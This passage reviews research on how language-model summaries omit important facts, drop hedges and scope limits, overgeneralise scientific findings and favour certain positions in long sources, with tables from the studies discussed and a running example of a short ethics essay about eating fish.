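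All eight models missed many more facts than they misstated. Depending on the model, the judge and the documents, between 28% and 56% of the important facts were missing, and between 0.2% and 5.7% were wrong. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites two hospital studies in which clinicians reviewed AI summaries. In one, they flagged 46 omissions and 5 unsupported claims in 147 summaries of patient charts. The gap was smaller in the other, where 47% of GPT-4's emergency department summaries contained omissions and 42% contained unsupported claims.

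Missing facts and factual errors are harder to tell apart than these percentages suggest. *ARC* gives two examples of decisions by GPT-4o, the judge. One summary of a paper on simulating fluids described an advantage of the new method but didn't mention that an earlier method lacked it, and GPT-4o recorded a factual error. Another summary, of a paper on animating bodies and faces, called the method's costs minimal and left out that they were slightly higher than a rival's. GPT-4o recorded that as a missing fact, although it seems the more misleading of the two. Still, the gap between 28% and 5.7% is wide enough that relabelling many of the cases wouldn't close it.

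The models also covered some argument roles better than others. In the court opinions, they covered conclusions better than issues or reasons, even when Elaraby and Litman compared arguments of similar length and position, so a reader learns who won but may not learn why. In the papers, they covered background claims worst. Telling four of the models to focus on the key arguments helped two of them modestly, and only on the court opinions.

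These sources were short, with opinions averaging 4,382 words and papers 6,505. The models tested were also far weaker than those people now use. The preference for conclusions may well hold for longer records, but *ARC* provides no evidence on them.

Specialists also disagree about which content is important. In an earlier study, two legal experts rated how well 90 summaries of legal opinions covered the important arguments, on a four-point scale. Their agreement was 0.46 on kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *ARC*'s score correlated at 0.59 with the experts' average rating, after the researchers removed three summaries that the two had rated very differently. A simple count of shared words reached 0.54, so analysing the argument improved the match only a little.

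### Testing one fact at a time

To find omissions, a checker has to start with the source, decide which of its claims matter, and look for each one in the summary. The work grows with the length of the source, and experts disagree about which claims matter.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests whether a summary depends on a fact that somebody has already picked. It uses a language model, which can assign a probability to any text, including a summary that someone else wrote. If the summary reports the fact, changing that fact in the source should make the summary less probable.

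1. Take a sentence from the source, such as "Nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well."
2. Replace the target fact with another of the same type, such as "two thirds", and leave everything else alone.
3. Give a model the original source and measure how probable it finds the summary. The measure is the average, over the summary's tokens, of the logarithm of each token's probability.
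4. Do the same with the altered source, keeping the summary word for word the same.
5. Subtract the second figure from the first. A large drop suggests that the summary covers the fact, and a drop near zero suggests that it doesn't.
6. Repeat with up to three replacements ("one half", "one third") and average the drops.

The drop is ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′), where S is the summary, X is the source, X′ is the altered source, and ℓ is the average from step 3.

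The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of summaries from meeting records. The summaries in each pair were nearly identical, but only one contained the target fact. The facts were reasons for decisions, qualifications, quantities, and a few details of time, cause or comparison. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters scored the summaries.

The results are AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) values. AUROC is the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen summary that omits its fact as more likely to have an omission than a randomly chosen summary that covers its fact. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The table shows the range across the four models, including the controls that tested whether the method was responding to the right thing.

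| What the researchers did to the source | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Replaced the fact, averaging up to three replacements | 0.764–0.825 |
| Replaced the fact once | 0.713–0.779 |
| Deleted the fact | 0.731–0.787 |
| Made a replacement that belonged to a different example | 0.533–0.553 |
| Deleted an unrelated passage | 0.493–0.527 |
| Replaced the fact, then subtracted the effect of harmless rewording | 0.591–0.624 |

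Changes in the wrong place had almost no effect, so the method does respond to the chosen fact. But replacing a word with a synonym also changes the probability of the summary (last row), and when the researchers subtract that effect, most of the method's ability disappears. In one example, changing "simple" to "complex" in the source sorted the pair correctly, but changing it to "straightforward", a synonym, reversed the order. The method seems to detect shared wording as much as shared meaning. A summary that reported a fact in new words might therefore look like one that left it out, which is a serious weakness when summary writers are supposed to rephrase.

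The omissions in the test were also mild. The summary counted as omitting "three quarters" said "a large share of primary schools" instead, which is less precise but keeps the main point. The omission of a whole decision might be easier to catch, but these pairs don't test that.

Each source was cut to a window of 3,500 characters, perhaps 600 words. To test facts in the 300,000-word record, someone would first have to choose them. With 500 facts and three replacements for each, a model would then have to process the record's 400,000 tokens about 1,500 times, or some 600 million tokens in all.

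### Learning from what specialists include

Doctors have written summaries of patients' stays for decades, so hospitals have a record of what doctors chose to include. *OmitEHR* uses these choices to learn which information is important. Its data cover 5,000 admissions to one academic medical center, each with a doctor's summary and an average of about 580 sentences of notes. It assesses whether information is important separately from whether a summary includes it.

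To measure importance, GPT-5-mini compared each of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes with the doctor's summary of the same stay. It classified 5.9% of the sentences as directly included in the summary and another 30.5% as indirectly reflected. The researchers then trained a much smaller model to predict, from the notes alone, which sentences a doctor would have included.

To check presence, the system takes a new patient's notes and an AI summary of them. The small model ranks the notes' sentences by importance and keeps the top 100. A large language model checks whether the summary covers each one, and the system reports any it misses, most important first. The large model does the same amount of checking however long the notes are. The process takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary.

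Lin and colleagues tested *OmitEHR* on 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, comparing it with a system in which GPT-5-mini judged the importance of every sentence. Two doctors reviewed the ten top-ranked omissions for each summary without knowing which system had produced which suggestion.

| | *OmitEHR* | GPT-5-mini judging importance |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions that at least one doctor confirmed | 141 of 250 | 83 of 250 |
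| Suggestions that both doctors confirmed | 71 of 250 | 17 of 250 |
| Confirmed omissions per summary (at least one doctor) | 5.64 | 3.32 |

In 24 of the 25 summaries, *OmitEHR* found at least one omission that both doctors confirmed. The doctors disagreed on 70 of its 250 suggestions, for a kappa of 0.43, close to the figure for the legal experts. When a doctor rejected a suggestion, it was usually because the information didn't matter enough. The summary already contained the information in only about a third of rejections.

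The doctors judged one sentence at a time, and nobody asked them what they would cut to make room for it. That comparison decides whether a short summary should have included the sentence. The doctors also read a model-written explanation of each suggestion, and they saw no decoy sentences to show how readily they said yes. So 5.64 may be too high as a count of real mistakes. It may also be too low, because the doctors saw only ten suggestions per summary, and the 100 sentences the system checked included about half of those labelled important. Some of the unchecked half were probably duplicates, since hospital notes are repetitive.

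The small model's advantage over a large language model is also less clear than the review suggests. *OmitEHR*'s small model was better at predicting GPT-5-mini's labels (AUROC of 0.828 against 0.806), but it had trained on labels of that kind. On the 300 sentences that doctors had labelled, GPT-5-mini scored higher (0.857 against 0.820), though the difference is too small to be reliable with so few sentences. The small model led again when the researchers counted as important only the sentences that doctors had directly included.

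A system that learns from specialists' past summaries also learns what specialists habitually leave out. If doctors seldom mention a patient's housing, the system will seldom flag its absence. It also needs thousands of past summaries of the same kind. A hospital has them, but a public inquiry usually happens once, so the system would have none to learn from.

### Dropping the exception from the fish essay

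Suppose a summary of the fish essay drops only statement 5, the exception for people who depend on fishing to live. The remaining claims are all accurate and as strong as in the essay, so the summary hasn't lost a hedge. If all six statements are important, the summary's coverage is five out of six, or 83%. Coverage would also be 83% if the summary dropped only statement 3, that most people in rich countries can eat well without fish.

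The four ways of deciding what is important treat the exception differently. If an expert's summary is the standard, leaving the exception out counts as an omission only if the expert included it. A checklist for essays would catch the omission if its designer had listed exceptions. The roles that Elaraby and Litman use for court opinions have no obvious place for statement 5, which is neither the conclusion nor a reason for it. A system trained on old abstracts would treat exceptions as the writers of those abstracts usually did, which may mean leaving them out because abstracts are short.

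The probability test could handle statement 5 once somebody had picked it out. If "people who depend on fishing to live" in the essay were changed to "people who live on islands", the probability of a summary without the exception should hardly change. But picking out the statement requires noticing that it matters, which is the difficult part.

The omission is easier to judge by the summary's purpose. Statement 5 tells readers whether the conclusion applies to them, so it matters whenever some of the intended readers fish to survive. Lack of space doesn't justify leaving it out, since it is twelve words long and the summary includes statement 6, which is fifteen. A supermarket chain deciding what to stock in a rich country could do without statement 5, because few of its customers catch their own food, but a charity that works with coastal villages would need it. A model told only to "summarise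 this essay" can't tell which of them is asking.

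## Lost qualifications about certainty and scope

Suppose the next summary of the fish essay keeps all six statements. It can still misreport them by dropping qualifications, which are words such as "probably", "most" and "perhaps" that limit a claim. A reader looking for omissions will still find every topic, but the claim is no longer the one the author made.

A summary can change a qualified claim in three ways. A change of certainty alters how sure the author sounds, as when "may" becomes "is". A change of scope alters who or what the claim covers, as when a finding about 200 patients at one hospital becomes a finding about patients in general. A change of force turns a description into advice. The table shows each change made to statements 2 and 4 of the essay, with the rest of the sentence unchanged.

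| Change | Statement 2: "Fish probably feel pain, though the evidence is disputed" | Statement 4: most people in rich countries "have some reason to stop eating fish, though perhaps no duty" |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | "Fish feel pain." | "Most of them have some reason to stop eating fish, but no duty." |
| Scope | "Sea creatures probably feel pain, though the evidence is disputed." | "People have some reason to stop eating fish, though perhaps no duty." |
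| Force | "Anglers should assume that fish feel pain, though the evidence is disputed." | "Most of them should stop eating fish." |

All six altered sentences would pass a quick check because each has an obvious counterpart in the essay. The changes don't always make a claim sound stronger. For example, dropping "perhaps" from "perhaps no duty" makes the author sound more certain but the conclusion milder.

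### Broader claims in summaries of research

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) provides most of the evidence on scope and force. It covers 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of journal abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals and half from journals covering many sciences. An abstract is usually a few hundred words long and an article several thousand, so these sources are far shorter than a 600-page record.

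Two coders labelled the conclusions in every source and every summary as "generalized" or "restricted". A conclusion was generalized if it contained any of these:

- A generic statement, which describes a whole category without saying how many of its members the claim covers. "Parental warmth is protective" is one.
- A result in the present tense. "The treatment was effective" describes one trial, while "the treatment is effective" describes the treatment wherever doctors use it.
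- Advice. "Patients with OCD benefit from CBT" is a description, and "doctors should recommend CBT for OCD" is advice.

Generic statements and the present tense widen a claim's scope, and rewording it as advice changes its force. The coders didn't record certainty. A third researcher, who did not know which texts came from models, independently coded 100 texts, and agreement was high (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95).

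One abstract reported a trial of dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes. At either of two weekly doses, the drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B reduced this to a generic statement, calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The statement omits the doses, the time period, the placebo comparison and the body mass index result, and it describes the drug as safe, which the original conclusion doesn't.

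A summary can widen the scope of a finding while expressing less certainty about it. According to another abstract, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of one kind of early heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results "suggest" that coffee "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats. "Suggest" is more cautious than the abstract's wording, but the present tense extends the finding beyond the trial.

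The next table gives the percentage of summaries of the 100 medical abstracts that contained a generalized conclusion. Only 20 of the abstracts themselves contained one. In the step-by-step prompt, the researchers told the model to take a deep breath and work through the problem in steps. In the accuracy prompt, they told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. They did not try every prompt on every model.

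| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | | |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | | |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |

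Peters and Chin-Yee calculate the rate of overgeneralisation by subtracting the share of abstracts that generalised, 20%, from the share of summaries that did. For ChatGPT-4o with the simple prompt, this net rate is 45%, because 48 summaries generalised where the abstract had not and 3 did not generalise where the abstract had. The widely quoted maximum of 73% is for one model, LLaMA 3.3, with one prompt.

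Three of the models released later (ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek) did worse than most of the earlier ones. The Claude models did best, and Peters and Chin-Yee found no statistically significant difference between those models' summaries and the abstracts. With only 100 abstracts, however, this is weak evidence that there was no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised twice as often as the abstracts did, and the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.064).

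Summaries changed the force of a claim much less often than its scope. Among the four older models, which also summarised the science abstracts, at most 5% of summaries added advice that the abstract lacked, and about as many dropped advice. The added advice could be close to what the abstract said. One abstract described its findings as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" for patients who already had heart disease, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that doctors should consider it a preferred diet, "particularly for men".

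### Asking for accuracy

The accuracy prompt made most models worse. Across the study, it nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion compared with the simple prompt. In the table, DeepSeek went from 46% to 87%, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved, from 31% to 24%.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that this may resemble what happens when people try not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop, but they call that explanation untested. The effect is also less certain than the size of DeepSeek's jump implies, since the overall p-value of 0.020 only just met the study's threshold of 0.025. The study also tested only one prompt wording, which mentioned inaccuracies in general but not scope. That wording doesn't rule out changing "was effective" to "is effective" if a model treats the second as an accurate report of the first.

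Telling the model which qualification to keep might work better. *KEEP-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models compress documents before answering a question about them, has a separate category for evidence that holds only under a condition. Its prompt tells the model not to omit the condition if the answer depends on it. That instruction requires a question, which a plain request for a summary doesn't include.

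### Human summaries of the same articles

For the 100 full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had human-written summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new research for doctors. These summaries were not statistically significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalized conclusions. For the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, the odds of containing such conclusions were 4.85 times those for the human summaries.

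The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but the figure compares odds, not probabilities. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 30% of the human summaries had contained a generalized conclusion, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, which is a little over twice the human rate and still a large gap. The comparison covers three models, none of them Claude, and human writers who are unusually careful. Press officers and journalists might have generalized at a rate closer to that of the models.

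### When a general statement is a fair simplification

Broad statements can be legitimate. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that science depends on generalising from samples, that the public wants to know what a result means for them, and that generic statements make difficult material easier to follow. They still counted a summary as overgeneralised when it made a broader claim than its source, without judging whether that claim was justified. Their reason was that someone who asks only for a summary should get what the source claims.

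In the newsletter essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects to that standard. He argues that abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a scientific paper, and that the discussion sections of the same papers routinely go further than the sentences the coders marked as errors. He also thinks some broadening is part of a summary's job, because readers expect it to help them make sense of the research. In his view, the study measures how closely summaries follow the wording of abstracts, and its results can't be used to distinguish exaggeration from ordinary inference.

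The objection has some merit when it comes to tense. In one printed example of overgeneralisation, DeepSeek wrote that bariatric surgery "is associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers in adults with obesity, where the abstract had "was associated". Few people would act differently on the two versions. The objection is weaker against the dulaglutide summary, which left out the placebo and the time limit, because those details would matter to a doctor. It is also weaker against the test on full articles, where the models had more than the abstract to work from and still generalised more than the experts did.

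Grawitch also ran the study's three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with two later models, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The errors did not reliably appear. He calls this anecdotal, and one article can't show much, but the models in the table are old and their exact rates may not hold for current ones.

Whether the coded changes matter depends partly on how people read them. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generics in science communication*. They took 18 one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine and wrote each as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, and with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". They recruited 192 laypeople (people with no more than an undergraduate degree) and 240 people with higher degrees, most of them in psychology or biomedicine. Everyone rated how widely each finding applied,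 how credible it was and how likely they were to use it, on five-point scales. The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, in 50 runs each.

Readers rated past-tense findings 0.36 points lower than generic ones for how widely they applied, and hedged findings 0.30 points lower, so the wording does change what readers take away. They also found past-tense findings slightly more credible than generic ones.

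Psychologists interpreted the generic findings more narrowly than laypeople did, by 0.32 points, and biomedical researchers by 0.48. Both models interpreted them more broadly than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by 0.25 points and DeepSeek by 0.53. A scientist who writes "statins reduce the risk" may therefore have limits in mind that neither the model nor the eventual reader infers.

Peters and colleagues also asked people and chatbots for the best way to report a clear, medium-sized effect. Among the people who chose a wording, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and 6% chose the bare "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare version in 52% of its runs, and one of its answers included the explanation that hedging can "dilute the message". DeepSeek's choices mostly matched people's. ChatGPT-5's preference may help explain why summaries contain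 so many generic statements, but rating a sentence is a different task from writing one, and the study can't establish the cause.

Laypeople read past-tense findings only somewhat less broadly than generic ones, so even if a summary kept its source's past tense throughout, many readers would still apply the findings to everyone.

### From "may" to "is"

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured certainty directly. Take a source text x and a model's rewrite of it y, and let c be the certainty a text expresses, from 0 to 1. The change in certainty is

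δ = c(y) − c(x)

and the rate of certainty distortion over a set of pairs is

certainty distortion = pairs in which δ is not zero ÷ all pairs

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds surer than the source. Because c can't be measured directly from a text, the researchers estimated δ by comparison. GPT-5.4-mini was not told which text was the original, and rated which one conveyed its main finding with greater certainty on a five-step scale with "no clear difference" in the middle. It did this twice, with the order of the texts swapped. If the two answers pointed in opposite directions, the pair counted as unchanged; otherwise, a slight shift counted as much as a large one.

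Each source was a single sentence. There were 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, and half of the X-ray sentences contained a hedge. Models paraphrased each sentence. They also rewrote the findings as *New York Times* reports and simplified the radiology sentences for patients. The table gives the certainty distortion for each task.

| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified | Average |
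|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 37.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 49.4% |

The first column is the most informative because the models changed the certainty of between 37.5% and 64% of the findings even when paraphrasing, which does not require making the text shorter or livelier.

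Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. A radiology report gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone, but Qwen3's paraphrase attributed the space to the disease. Llama 3.3 was an exception on the radiology sentences, where it lowered certainty more often than it raised it. GPT-5.4 nano raised and lowered certainty about equally often on the scientific findings, but not on radiology.

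Part of any such pattern arises because a sentence that is already certain can't become much more so. Belem and colleagues checked for this by comparing equal numbers of tentative and confident sources. On the scientific findings, four of the five models raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the tentative sources but lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the confident ones.

These were mostly small, cheap models. Larger models did better in some families but not in others. On the news task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of findings, compared with 74.8% for Haiku. The full GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%, slightly more than its nano version, but it was more often too cautious than too sure, lowering certainty in 31% of findings and raising it in 15.1%.

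### Repeated paraphrases

Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own paraphrase, up to five times, and compared every version with the original. Almost all of the distortion in the scientific findings appeared in the first paraphrase, but in the radiology sentences it kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share whose certainty it had lowered barely changed.

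If every pass had raised the certainty of a fifth of the sentences that were still intact, 67% would have been changed after five passes. The later passes therefore did less harm than the first, but didn't undo it. Radiology reports contain about three times as many hedges per hundred words as the scientific findings (4.84 against 1.54), so they had more left to lose after the first pass, which may be why the two differ.

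In the 300,000-word example of hierarchical merging, a claim went through four rounds of rewriting. Merging selects content as well as rewording it, and this study didn't test merging, so the 40% rate doesn't carry over, but the direction of the drift is a concern.

### How far to trust the certainty figures

People don't agree much about how certain a sentence sounds. Belem and colleagues asked 129 people to compare 240 of the pairs, and their agreement was about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4-mini matched the average human judgment better than a typical individual did (a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34). This makes it reasonably good for comparing models over hundreds of pairs, but poor for judging whether a particular rewrite went too far. A distortion rate of 45% means the judge perceived a shift in 45% of pairs, and many readers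 would have noticed no shift in some of those.

The researchers also ran a first test on whole documents, where models paraphrased, simplified or summarised 500 academic abstracts and reworked the findings sections of 800 radiology reports. The distortion rates were lower, at 15% to 25% of claims in the abstracts and 2% to 5% of sentences in the radiology reports. In the abstracts, though, increases in certainty outnumbered decreases by between 3 to 1 and 11 to 1. In these tests the judge first had to match claims in the source to sentences in the output, and nobody has thoroughly checked that step against human readers.

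Prompts helped here, unlike in the study of overgeneralisation. Telling the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty cut the distortion rate from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, which removed the overall bias, but about four in ten rewrites still overstated or understated the certainty.

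The two studies have conflicting results on temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness a model uses to pick each token. Peters and Chin-Yee found the odds of a generalized conclusion 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and recommend the lower setting. Belem and colleagues found that certainty distortion rose by 9% to 20% at temperature 0. The studies used different models and tasks and measured different kinds of change, so a user who turns the temperature down could get fewer overgeneralized conclusions but more distorted certainty.

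### People inflate findings too

Human writers also change the certainty of findings. Earlier research cited by Belem and colleagues found that about 30% of scientific findings became inflated in media coverage. Belem and colleagues also ran their judge on news sentences people had written about the same findings, and it detected a change of certainty in 23.9% of them, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news versions. The comparison is loose because the human sentences came from real articles whose writers had other sources and aims, but it suggests that the models weren't merely reproducing the average level of distortion in science journalism.

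Utrecht University's announcement of the overgeneralisation study is a small example of lost qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee tested ten models, most recently in March 2025, and six generalised significantly more than the abstracts did. The headline, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, uses the present tense and extends the result to leading chatbots in general. The text below it says the models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, although the study did not assess whether the broader conclusions were inaccurate.

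Scientists also omit qualifications in their own papers. DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues (2019) found in *Generic language in scientific communication* that 89% of 1,149 psychology articles described results with generic statements. A faithful summary of such an article repeats the generic statement, so readers have to check the methods section for the limits of the finding.

The source documents may also be losing qualifications. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after the spread of language models and found that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" had fallen by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" held steady. Authors' use of models that remove caution could explain the drop, but this is unproven, and the figures cover only one field.

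In medicine, researchers call it "spin" when an abstract presents a trial's results more favourably than the data justify. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) found that models could identify spin in cancer abstracts when asked to, but that it influenced their interpretation of the results more than it did clinicians'. The models also carried the spin over into plain-language versions of the abstracts. Such a version may be faithful to the abstract but not to the full trial report.

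### Qualifications in longer sources

None of these studies used a source longer than a journal article. There are two reasons to expect long documents to be harder, but these studies tested neither.

A long report often states a qualification once and then relies on it, whereas an abstract usually puts it next to the claim it limits. Suppose the introduction to a housing inquiry defines "residents" as tenants of the council's tower blocks, and page 300 says that residents opposed the sale. A summary that copies the sentence from page 300 word for word changes its scope, because readers will take "residents" to mean everyone who lives in the area. If the model worked through the inquiry in pieces, the piece containing page 300 didn't include the definition. An AI agent that compresses its own history can similarly lose a standing rule from early in the session.

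Limited space can also lead summary writers to drop qualifications. In a summary of a very long document, the phrase "though the evidence is disputed" takes up more words than the average source page gets. Dropping it leaves room for another claim, which raises the coverage score as long as the scorer accepts the unhedged claim as a match.

### The fish essay under both measures

The two measures would catch different errors in a summary of the fish essay. "Fish probably feel pain" is a generic statement in the present tense, so the coders in Peters and Chin-Yee's study would have to label the essay itself "generalized". A summary that dropped "probably" would get the same label, so this would count as no change. The certainty judge should detect the difference because it compares how sure the two texts sound.

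Statement 4 reverses this. "People have some reason to stop eating fish, though perhaps no duty" is as certain as the original, so the certainty judge should report no difference. The coders separately counted quantified claims that became generic, and that count would include the loss of "most". They might disagree over "most of them should stop eating fish", since it isn't obvious whether "some reason to stop" was already advice. The scheme was built for scientific results, which authors usually report in the past tense, whereas ethics essays, like much legal reasoning, are written entirely in the present tense.

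Neither measure would detect the error in "Sea creatures probably feel pain, though the evidence is disputed". This sentence is as hedged and as generic as statement 2, but it also covers crabs and jellyfish, which the essay never mentions.

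## Position in the document, and summaries made from summaries

A claim's position in a long source can affect both whether a summary includes it and how accurately the summary reports it. Researchers call both effects position bias, but they are separate failures. For example, a summary of a twenty-day public inquiry has lower coverage if it leaves out the middle days, nine to twelve, and lower precision if it includes day ten but credits the evidence to the wrong witness.

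A model that summarises each day of the record separately can't skip day ten. But it then has to combine the twenty summaries, and each extra round of summarising is another chance to drop or change a claim.

### Which parts of a source a summary draws on

Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, traced summaries by six models back to their sources. They took each pair of neighbouring words in a summary, found where the pair occurred in the source, and counted the matches in each twentieth of the source. The models drew far more on the first fifth of the source than human writers did. Part of this was unavoidable, because the models had context windows of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens and the ends of longer sources were cut off.

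A second test therefore looked only at the text each model had received. The researchers matched summary sentences to source sentences and found that the first and last tenths of the input supplied much more than their share. On medical papers and television scripts, every model drew more on both ends of the input than on the middle. The input often stopped before the document did, and it stopped at different points for different models because their windows differed in size. Authors are unlikely to have put something important at each of those points, so the extra weight on the end of the input probably comes from the models.

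The curve's high start is harder to interpret. News stories open with the main facts, research papers open with an abstract, and inquiry reports often open with findings and close with recommendations. A good summary of these documents should draw heavily on their first and last pages, so an uneven curve alone doesn't show that a model is neglecting anything.

*Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models* (Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra, 2024) counts a model as having position bias only if it draws on different parts of the source than people do. The study divided each article into ten segments and matched every summary sentence to the article sentence with the most similar wording. It then compared how the model's matches and the human matches were distributed across the segments, using Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest amount of shifting, measured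 as share times distance, that turns one distribution into the other. For example, if people take half their sentences from the first segment and half from the tenth, while a model takes all of its sentences from the first, half of the model's share would have to move nine segments, which gives a distance of 4.5 segments.

On two news collections and a set of Reddit posts, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 mostly drew on the same segments as people. On XSum, a collection of BBC articles with summaries of one or two sentences, the models favoured the opening, while people drew evenly on the whole article. Chhabra and colleagues suggest that extreme compression may be the reason, since a model with room for one sentence may pick an early one. If so, a summary of a 600-page record could have the same bias. But the XSum result may be partly an artefact of how summary sentences were matched to segments.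 Maynez and colleagues had found that the journalists' summaries of such articles often include content that isn't in the article. A sentence like that could match almost any segment, which would make human choices look more evenly spread than they were.

Another design removes the author's ordering by using several news articles about the same event, which researchers can shuffle because they have no natural order. Ravaut and colleagues went further and used only one relevant document, which they moved through every position in a set of five or seven documents that were otherwise unrelated. They instructed the model to summarise only the document labelled relevant. Because that document stayed the same, any change in quality could only come from its position. They concluded that models neglect the middle in summarisation, as earlier work had found for question answering.

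Shuffling the parts of a single text is a poor way to test the effect of position. If chapter nine comes before chapter two, names appear before they are introduced, and a summary could get worse for that reason alone. The best-controlled results therefore come from sets of separate documents, which resemble a case file of dozens of filings but not a novel.

### Whether models report the middle less accurately

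Ravaut and colleagues mainly measured where content came from and how closely summaries resembled human ones. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, asked whether summaries were also less faithful to the middle of the source. A naive score mixes how much a summary covers each part of the source with how faithful it is to that part. Suppose a source has five documents and a summary has five sentences, each reporting a different document perfectly. Checking the whole summary against any one document finds support for only one sentence in five, so the summary scores 20% on every document despite having no errors.

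Wan and colleagues solved this by first working out which document each sentence was about. An automatic checker scored the sentence against each document in turn, and the researchers kept the highest score:

score of a sentence = the highest of its support scores across all the documents

The document that gave the highest score counts as the sentence's source. In the example above, all five sentences now score 100%. The researchers could then compare the scores of sentences about the first document, the second and so on. A second way of matching sentences to documents showed the same trend. But an invented sentence has no source, so the method assigns its low score to whichever document resembles it most.

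In five of the six collections, the sources averaged between 805 and 7,562 words, each with five or ten documents or sections. Sources in the sixth, SummHay, were the only ones near book length, averaging about 88,000 words (about 117,000 tokens) across 100 documents. The summaries came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, and models from the Llama 3.1 and Mixtral families. For SummHay, the researchers reused existing summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

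In four of the five shorter collections, sentences about the middle documents were mostly less faithful than those about the first and last. Two of these collections were research papers, whose middle sections hold methods and results that may be harder to report than an introduction. The other two were sets of separate documents in random order, so that explanation doesn't apply to them. The fifth collection, where the instructions asked for a synthesis across ten news articles, did not show this pattern. On SummHay, GPT-4o and Claude Opus were less faithful to the middle, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was more faithful to it but had a lower average than the other two.

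The researchers also rearranged the documents and had GPT-4o summarise them again. They ranked the documents by similarity to a reference summary, then put the most important ones first, in the middle or last. The table gives the average faithfulness score under each arrangement.

| Collection | Words per source | Original order | Important first | Important in the middle | Important last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
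| MultiXScience* | 805 | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| PubMed | 2,850 | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews* | 4,926 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| ArXiv | 5,826 | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| SummHay* | 87,913 | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

\* The original order was random.

Wan and colleagues conclude that summaries are generally most faithful when the documents are in their original order or the important ones come first. Their figures give little support for putting the important documents first, which was never the best arrangement. Putting them in the middle was worst in two collections and best in two others, both made up of research papers. The researchers also report that the score was most sensitive to the middle arrangement, but their measure of sensitivity counts changes in either direction, so it includes the improvements in those two collections.

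The three collections whose documents are in random order give the fairest test. In all three, GPT-4o did better with the important documents last than in the middle, by 1.6 points on MultiNews, 6.1 on MultiXScience and 18.1 on SummHay. On MultiNews and MultiXScience, though, it did better with the random order than with any of the three deliberate arrangements. Position can't easily explain that, so differences of two or three points may be noise.

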